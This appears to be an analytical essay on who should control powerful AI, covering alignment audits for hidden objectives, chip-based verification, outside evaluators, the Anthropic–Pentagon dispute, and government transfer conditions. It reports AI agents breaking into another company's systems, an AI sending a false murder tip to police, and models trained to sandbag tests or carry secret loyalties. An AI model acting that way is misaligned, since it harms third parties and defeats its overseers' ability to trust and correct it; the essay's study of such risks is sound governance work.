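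Forethought therefore recommends that developers keep logs and review them for suspicious patterns, taking each user's job into account. Reviewing logs helps only if a plotter needs many bad answers from the model. An AI that controls weapons might do catastrophic harm with a single bad answer, so Forethought argues that armed forces should not use such systems until they are far more reliable than today's.

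Retraining is a bigger gap, because technical staff often retrain copies of a model for research, and any retraining could produce a version that no longer follows the specification. Forethought tentatively suggests that developers log all retraining and automatically test every resulting model, but says the problem needs more research.

The rule also has to survive into each successor. If each new model has a 95% chance of keeping it intact, the chance that it lasts through ten generations is

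0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

Ten generations may not take long. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. At that pace, ten would take little more than a year. The 95% figure is hypothetical, and developers might repair a weakened rule, but only if they noticed the problem and wanted to fix it.

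### Controls on the people who train the model

Since a rule in the model lasts only as long as its trainers respect it, most of Forethought's remedies apply to the trainers.

One is an *alignment audit*, which investigates whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought cites an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) in which teams of auditors looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. Forethought concludes that auditors need access to the model's internal workings and its training data, and ideally to the training code and a record of who changed it. If a company worried about exposing its secrets, auditors might instead question an AI that had read the material but could not leak it.

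Auditors also need enough time, and they have not always had it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and a researcher from another organisation investigated. They had six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An audit for secret loyalties could involve far more material, and the people who wrote it might be trying to hide something.

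To keep senior executives from secretly using a version of the model that lacks safeguards, a developer could log each use, require several people to approve it, or create such a version only for a particular test and delete it afterwards. It could also have one team write the specification, another turn it into training data, and a third train the model. Someone on only one of these teams would find it much harder to give the model a secret loyalty.

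After training, the developer can compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If several people keep copies, they can later check that the model in use is the one that passed the audit.

The five could probably give every approval the rules required among themselves. Shared approval would therefore bind them only if at least one approver were someone they could neither dismiss nor reward, and who held something they needed, such as part of a key.

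The last remedy is to give more people access to the model's capabilities. Forethought proposes that the public should ideally have access to AI that is good at strategy and general intellectual work. If that is too dangerous, it proposes access for many of the company's employees, its auditors, and the executive and legislative branches of government. A parliament with advice as good as the chief executive's would be harder to outwit, although it would not have the chief executive's millions of copies of the model.

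Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these controls, but expects removal to be harder if the controls are not burdensome and people understand why they exist. This is a reason to avoid excessive caution, because a rule that slows everyone's work gives a leader a respectable excuse to abolish it. Government oversight is more durable, since a company can't remove it alone. The main benefit of controls inside the company may be that removing them warns the staff. If a chief executive suddenly abolished the approval rule, employees would be alarmed and might still be able to act.

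### Known systems and hidden ones

An outsider has to confirm that the systems a developer has declared are as it describes them, and also that it has no others. The first task is mainly a matter of access. Suppose that a company declares 50 data centres and breaks its agreement in five of them. If inspectors visit 20 at random, the chance that they miss all five is

(30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47 × 46) ≈ 7%

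so they have a 93% chance of visiting at least one where something is wrong. Whether they recognise it there is another matter, but they can improve their odds by visiting more sites.

Visiting every data centre that a company has declared would not reveal an undeclared one. To find it, inspectors have to look for indirect signs, such as chip purchases, heavy electricity use, or staff who know about it. Finding nothing would not prove that no undeclared data centre exists.

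How much a failed search tells them depends on how good the search was. Suppose outsiders think there is a 10% chance that a developer has a hidden system, and can tolerate only 2%, which was the limit in Patell and Guest's condition with the numbers used earlier. A search that would find such a system half the time, and finds nothing, lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

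which is not enough. To get down to 2%, the search would have to be good enough to find a hidden system about 82% of the time.

Outsiders depend heavily on what a developer discloses. METR's researchers could describe the three unreleased models at Anthropic because Anthropic had shared information about them, including codenames. There is no sign that Anthropic was hiding any others, but a less candid company could have given METR a shorter list.

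### Chips that could vouch for their use

A hidden copy of a model can't run without chips, and chips are easier to count than copies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the checks into the chips themselves.

Their design puts each AI chip, or several together, into a sealed enclosure with a second processor, which they call a guarantee processor. All data going to or from the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the data and sign statements about what the chip has done, using a secret key stored inside. If someone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases the key so nobody can use it to sign false statements. It could also disable the chip permanently.

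The chips can combine their records into a statement that training stayed below a limit, while revealing little else. Suppose 100,000 chips train a model, and each has performed at most 5 × 10²¹ operations on it. The total is at most 5 × 10²⁶, half the amount at which MacAskill's draft treaty would require permission. Outsiders would learn that training stayed below the limit, but not the model's design or training data.

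Such chips could support several kinds of promise. They could confirm their approximate location and show that a model had passed a standard test without revealing the model. A developer could also let another country run its model on sealed chips there. The country could use the model privately, and the developer could not later take it away, but the country could not copy the weights or remove the safeguards. The strictest version would require several states to approve any large new training run. The five could then own every chip in their data centres and still need permission from people abroad to retrain their model at scale.

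However, the chips can provide evidence only about their own computations. If the company also had 20,000 ordinary chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, running them at full speed for a year could add about 6 × 10²⁶ operations and push the total over the limit. So someone would still have to look for undeclared chips. Test results are weak evidence too, because a developer could train a model to do badly on a test, and it is very difficult to check for this without exposing the developer's secrets. Every party would also have to trust the factories that made the devices, and Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open so that anyone can examine it.

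Nobody has built the complete system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible and expect that companies could develop its main parts within years. Some of the work is already under way because customers want to keep their data and models secret, and chip makers sell processors that encrypt what they handle. As of April 2025, Nvidia's version did not work across the many chips needed to train a large model, but the company had suggested that its next generation would. Early versions of the full design might have weaker seals and simpler rules. Developers would also have to replace or refit the chips they already own. If powerful AI arrives in two or three years, much of the world's compute may still lack such devices.

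That is one reason to combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, such as through whistleblower protection programmes. Much of the technology still needs to be built or tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) also examines how states could check compliance with AI agreements, which matters because they may refuse to sign one they can't verify.

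Layers can achieve together what none could achieve alone. If each of six methods had only a 25% chance of finding a hidden system, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.75⁶ ≈ 82%

which is just enough in the example above. But if a company kept its secret project in a country that admitted no inspectors and punished whistleblowers, most of the methods would fail together.

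Human sources may be the most useful layer of verification for now, since they need no new hardware. They are also the layer most vulnerable to automation, because a secret project that would otherwise need 200 engineers might need only five if it ran on AI, leaving fewer people who might talk.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to verification in practice is access for outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI promised them employee-like access in September 2026 and let them in later that year. LBC's *Tech giants pledge action after AI chief urges slowdown* (2026) quotes Amodei as pledging "permanent" access. He also said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings without editorial control.

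*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, reports that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic told Reuters that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position towards some evaluators.

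The agreements that followed differ a good deal. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports the terms at Anthropic. The terms at OpenAI come mostly from the companies' announcements, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Six people with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
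| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The part of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Narrow | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, documents and staff | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

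OpenAI also agreed to let METR examine misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training and will publish some of what it learns.

Critics say that OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments. Under its terms, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or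 Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which at least tells readers where to be suspicious.

The best example of what redactions do comes from a separate Anthropic project that began before the embedded programme. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals and describe in general terms what was missing. Its main finding was that Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details could have shown other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly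 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

His argument is reasonable, but it will apply more strongly as a company's lead grows, because the facts that best show how far ahead a developer is are also the ones its rivals most want. Redactions had mattered much less in a pilot study that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in the year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

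Evaluators can publicly disagree with the developers they evaluate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Such a dispute is worth having in public because a company has an interest in finding that it has not crossed its own thresholds.

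Evaluators can't demand a document, interview someone against the company's wishes or stop a training run, and their access depends on agreements with companies that chose them. Even a parliament has had trouble getting information. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, on the grounds that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter of the same title, asking to see the report in confidence by 11 December, since that would not require publishing anything.

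His committee wants to replace such requests with legal powers. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee proposed a regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and suspend services. Britain has no such regulator yet, and one would have more power over what an American company did in Britain than over what it did elsewhere.

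Most of these evaluators are also looking for a different problem. Apollo examines whether a model might work against its developers. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be doing what one of its developers intended, so an assessor who tested only for disobedience could easily pass it. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, because it covers the company's practices. Evaluators could extend it to ask who can use models without safeguards, who can approve retraining, and whether the five could do both without anyone else knowing.

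### The cost of a limit nobody can change

If technical methods improved until nobody could remove a limit on an AI, nobody could correct a mistake in that limit either. In 1850 Congress required officials to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Some officials refused, and Congress later repealed the law. If machines that nobody could alter had enforced it, they would have kept returning people to slavery even after the repeal.

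A permanent limit on AI could go wrong in less obvious ways. A rule against overthrowing governments might protect a dictator who had taken office legally. A ban on retraining without the original board's consent would stop the five from corrupting the model, but it might also stop a later, elected holder from repairing it.

Petrie and colleagues try to avoid this by making their rules changeable. Each device would need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and would stop working without them. Anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. If the five own the chips and write the updates, the limit binds nobody. If a group of states decides, much depends on how many must agree.

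Suppose each of nine states has an 80% chance of supporting a change that corrects a real mistake, and a 30% chance of supporting one that would help somebody seize power, perhaps because of threats or bribes. If they decide independently, the chances of each change passing are as follows.

| States that must agree | Good change passes | Bad change passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98% | 10% |
| 6 of 9 | 91% | 2.5% |
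| 9 of 9 | 13% | 0.002% |

Requiring all nine would stop almost every abuse but also most corrections. With these numbers, two-thirds looks like a sensible compromise, but it would be much less safe if one powerful state could influence several of the others.

The updates also create the same risk of extortion as chips held abroad. If six of the nine states had to approve each update, any four could switch off every chip that relied on it by withholding approval, including chips that hospitals and banks used for ordinary work. Petrie and colleagues consider allowing certain uses irrevocably, so that no later vote could forbid them, even if allowing one turned out to be a mistake.

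## Whether a government would be a safer holder

Anyone whose approval is needed to change a powerful AI shares control of it, so a developer that wants to give up control has to decide who should get it. The most obvious candidate is its own government. The government has soldiers who could guard a data centre, and it could probably take over the company anyway if it acted early enough.

### What elections and courts add

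Voters can dismiss a government, it needs money from a legislature, and people can challenge its decisions in court. Most people in a democracy accept that the state may use force within the law, but nobody has given a chief executive the right to decide which wars an AI may help to fight. The five might be wiser than the officials who replaced them, but the public would have no regular way to remove them if they weren't.

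But these checks work slowly. Suppose a US president receives the AI just after an election and needs two years to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. The next presidential election would come two years after that, too late to prevent the replacement.

### Why an army makes the danger greater

Forethought lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A head of state already commands an army, whereas a company that wanted to seize a country would first have to build or take over one.

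In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state brings all advanced AI development into a new government agency, citing national security, and gets sole access to its best systems. The systems help the ruling party win landslide elections, and they monitor the population and identify opponents to prosecute. The leader then uses AI to attack the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. Eventually the leader dissolves the legislature, and nobody is in a position to object.

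Many of the early steps could be legal. Governments have powers they rarely use in full because they don't have the staff. A tax authority can't examine every citizen's records for small errors, but millions of copies of an AI could, and a president could then prosecute only political opponents for their errors.

Suppose a president can stay in office illegally only if soldiers, officials and the country's leading AI company all go along, and each has a 20% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the plan has a

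0.2³ = 0.8%

chance of working. If the president controls an AI that can do the work of all three, nobody is left to refuse. Real groups influence one another, so 0.8% is probably too low, but the example shows what a transfer could remove. Beforehand, the company has the AI and the government has the army, and each can obstruct the other. Afterwards, the government has both. Forethought therefore advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they need to do so to reduce other risks.

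### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) tried to make Anthropic drop its last limits on military use of Claude. According to the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but wanted to keep these two.

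Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. The surveillance problem is the same as the one with the unused tax powers, since a lawful activity may be tolerable only because nobody has enough staff to do it to everyone. Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

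On 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would name it a *supply chain risk*, a label that can bar a supplier from sensitive government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, had written the memo justifying it. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

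### Two court rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled against it by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how the laws differ.

| | District court, August | Appeals court, September |
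|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | The risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | The risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Whether it covers Anthropic | No, because the company openly enforced its terms in good faith | Yes, because Anthropic trained restrictions into Claude, whatever its motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
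| Result | The first designation and the wider bans were illegal | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

The courts could disagree about the designations because the laws use different words. Their real conflict is over the government's motive.

They also emphasised different facts. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests or change a model once the Pentagon had it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court, stressed that Anthropic could train its limits into the model itself. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that he thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". Both could be right, since a model that nobody can change from outside may still refuse an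 order because of how it was trained.

His reasoning is a problem for anyone who wants AI to refuse illegitimate orders. Forethought recommends technically enforced limits in government contracts because officials can't remove them on their own. Under the September ruling, officials can exclude a supplier because it is able to build such limits. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for hostile acts such as sabotage, and warned that contractors would now have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

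On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The September ruling remained in force.

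### Whether the refusal was a veto or a check

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*). Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier the armed forces depend on should not keep control over lawful uses of its technology. This argument applies even if Anthropic's two limits were wise, because another company might refuse to help defend an ally, and voters could not overrule it.

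Others saw the refusal as protection for the public. FIRE (2026), a free-speech group, and its allies argued that the Constitution protected Anthropic's design choices, and that defending the company's rights would protect all Americans. The two forbidden uses are also among the most useful to a would-be dictator, since autonomous weapons can replace soldiers who might disobey, and mass surveillance can find opponents before they organise. A company that withholds them helps to check such a leader, as reluctant officers and officials have done in the past.

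Which description fits better depends partly on whether the government can buy AI from another supplier. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Anthropic's refusal denied the Pentagon one supplier's product but didn't stop it from using AI, so "veto" was an exaggeration and the refusal was also a weak check. If Anthropic had been far ahead of every rival, its refusal could have prevented an elected government from carrying out a policy, and the government would have had a much stronger reason to compel the company.

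In the March *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, Lin wrote that the court did not have to decide who should set such limits, because that was a question of public policy. Congress could answer that question. If it had banned both uses, "all lawful uses" would have excluded them, and Anthropic would have had no reason to insist on its own terms.

### Oversight without new laws

The government has also claimed authority over AI companies without passing laws to define that authority. On 4 October, days after the companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. At its first meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, or until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned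 a report on AI risks but discussed no new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Its leaders had already given companies what sounded like an order. Anthropic had disclosed that its AI sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and misused government websites, in one case submitting 20 incomplete visa applications during tests. The task force replied that companies must report such incidents and repair the harm, and that this was "not optional", as VandeHei and Allen report. Clayton said the public wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and that the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

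Incident reports could help a government notice that a company was losing control of its models or pulling far ahead. Companies may well comply without a law because they have seen what happened to Anthropic. But if the duty to report depends on what officials will tolerate, they can enforce it against critics and overlook it for friends. Michael, who called Anthropic hostile in his memo, is also building the reporting system.

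Congress has no obvious part in this arrangement. Trump has also directed federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks for information about their government work, and to work with the White House on those requests, according to a summary on the same page as Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. If the same practice applied to a powerful AI, the president could influence what legislators learned about a system they were supposed to oversee.

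### How a transfer might look from abroad

Americans might feel safer if their government took the AI from five executives, while people in China might feel less safe. Patell and Guest warn that a foreign government might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war, if it came to believe that the United States would use powerful AI to threaten its survival. The researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely this is.

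Some foreign observers already connect American companies with the American state. When Google DeepMind built a program that played the board game Go better than any human, Chinese military researchers linked the company's abilities to US state power. A formal transfer to the government would remove any remaining doubt about who controlled the technology. Clayton's view of the race might not reassure those observers either. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports that he told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high".

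Suppose that a foreign state can tolerate at most a 2% chance of attack, the limit used earlier. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the US government will gain control of a company's AI, and a 5% chance that it would then attack. The total is

0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5%

so the foreign state leaves the company alone. After a transfer, the risk is 5%, even though nobody's intentions have changed. This leaves out the danger from the company itself, which could be larger or smaller. A foreign state that expected Washington to take over the company anyway would also see less difference, and Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic gave it some reason to expect that.

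### Conditions on the recipient

The five could reduce both dangers by attaching conditions to the transfer while the government still needed their cooperation.

One condition is that control is divided within the state. The executive could run the data centres, while a court and a committee with legislators from both main parties each held part of the key needed to retrain the model. The legislature would need its own technical experts, or it would have to rely on the executive to explain what it was approving. Division protects citizens less if one party controls all three bodies. It also does little to protect foreigners if all three bodies support a war. Foreigners would be safer if another country held part of the key, as the members of MacAskill's joint project would.

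The transfer should also require a vote of the legislature. If a president could take control under an existing emergency law, a few officials might agree on the terms with the five in private. A new law would make the terms public and give opponents a chance to change them. Passing it would take longer, so legislators would have to prepare it before a company had a decisive lead.

The same law could bar the government from the two uses of the AI that Anthropic refused and from any use to help the ruling party, which Forethought also wants to rule out. For other countries, Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for national sovereignty into model specifications. The United States has already promised such respect in the United Nations Charter. The rule would send those countries a signal even if Americans could get around it, and a stronger one if Americans could change it only through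 a demanding public process. But the officials bound by these restrictions must not be able to retrain the model alone.

Finally, the government's authority could expire after, say, two years unless the legislature renewed it, so that inaction would end the arrangement. It also matters that the legislature decides on renewal. US presidents can renew a national emergency without Congress's approval, and they have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

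If legislators had a 40% chance of stopping an abusive government at each vote, the chance that they would do so within three votes is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

compared with 40% for a single vote. However, a government that used the AI to persuade or intimidate legislators would face weaker opposition each time. An expiry date also does little for a foreign state that fears an attack next month.

The law would have to name who takes control when the government's authority ends, and give them the means to take it. If officials still had the weights and enough chips, they could keep using the AI after that. The time limit would be harder to evade if the chips needed regular updates from outside the executive, as in Petrie and colleagues' design.
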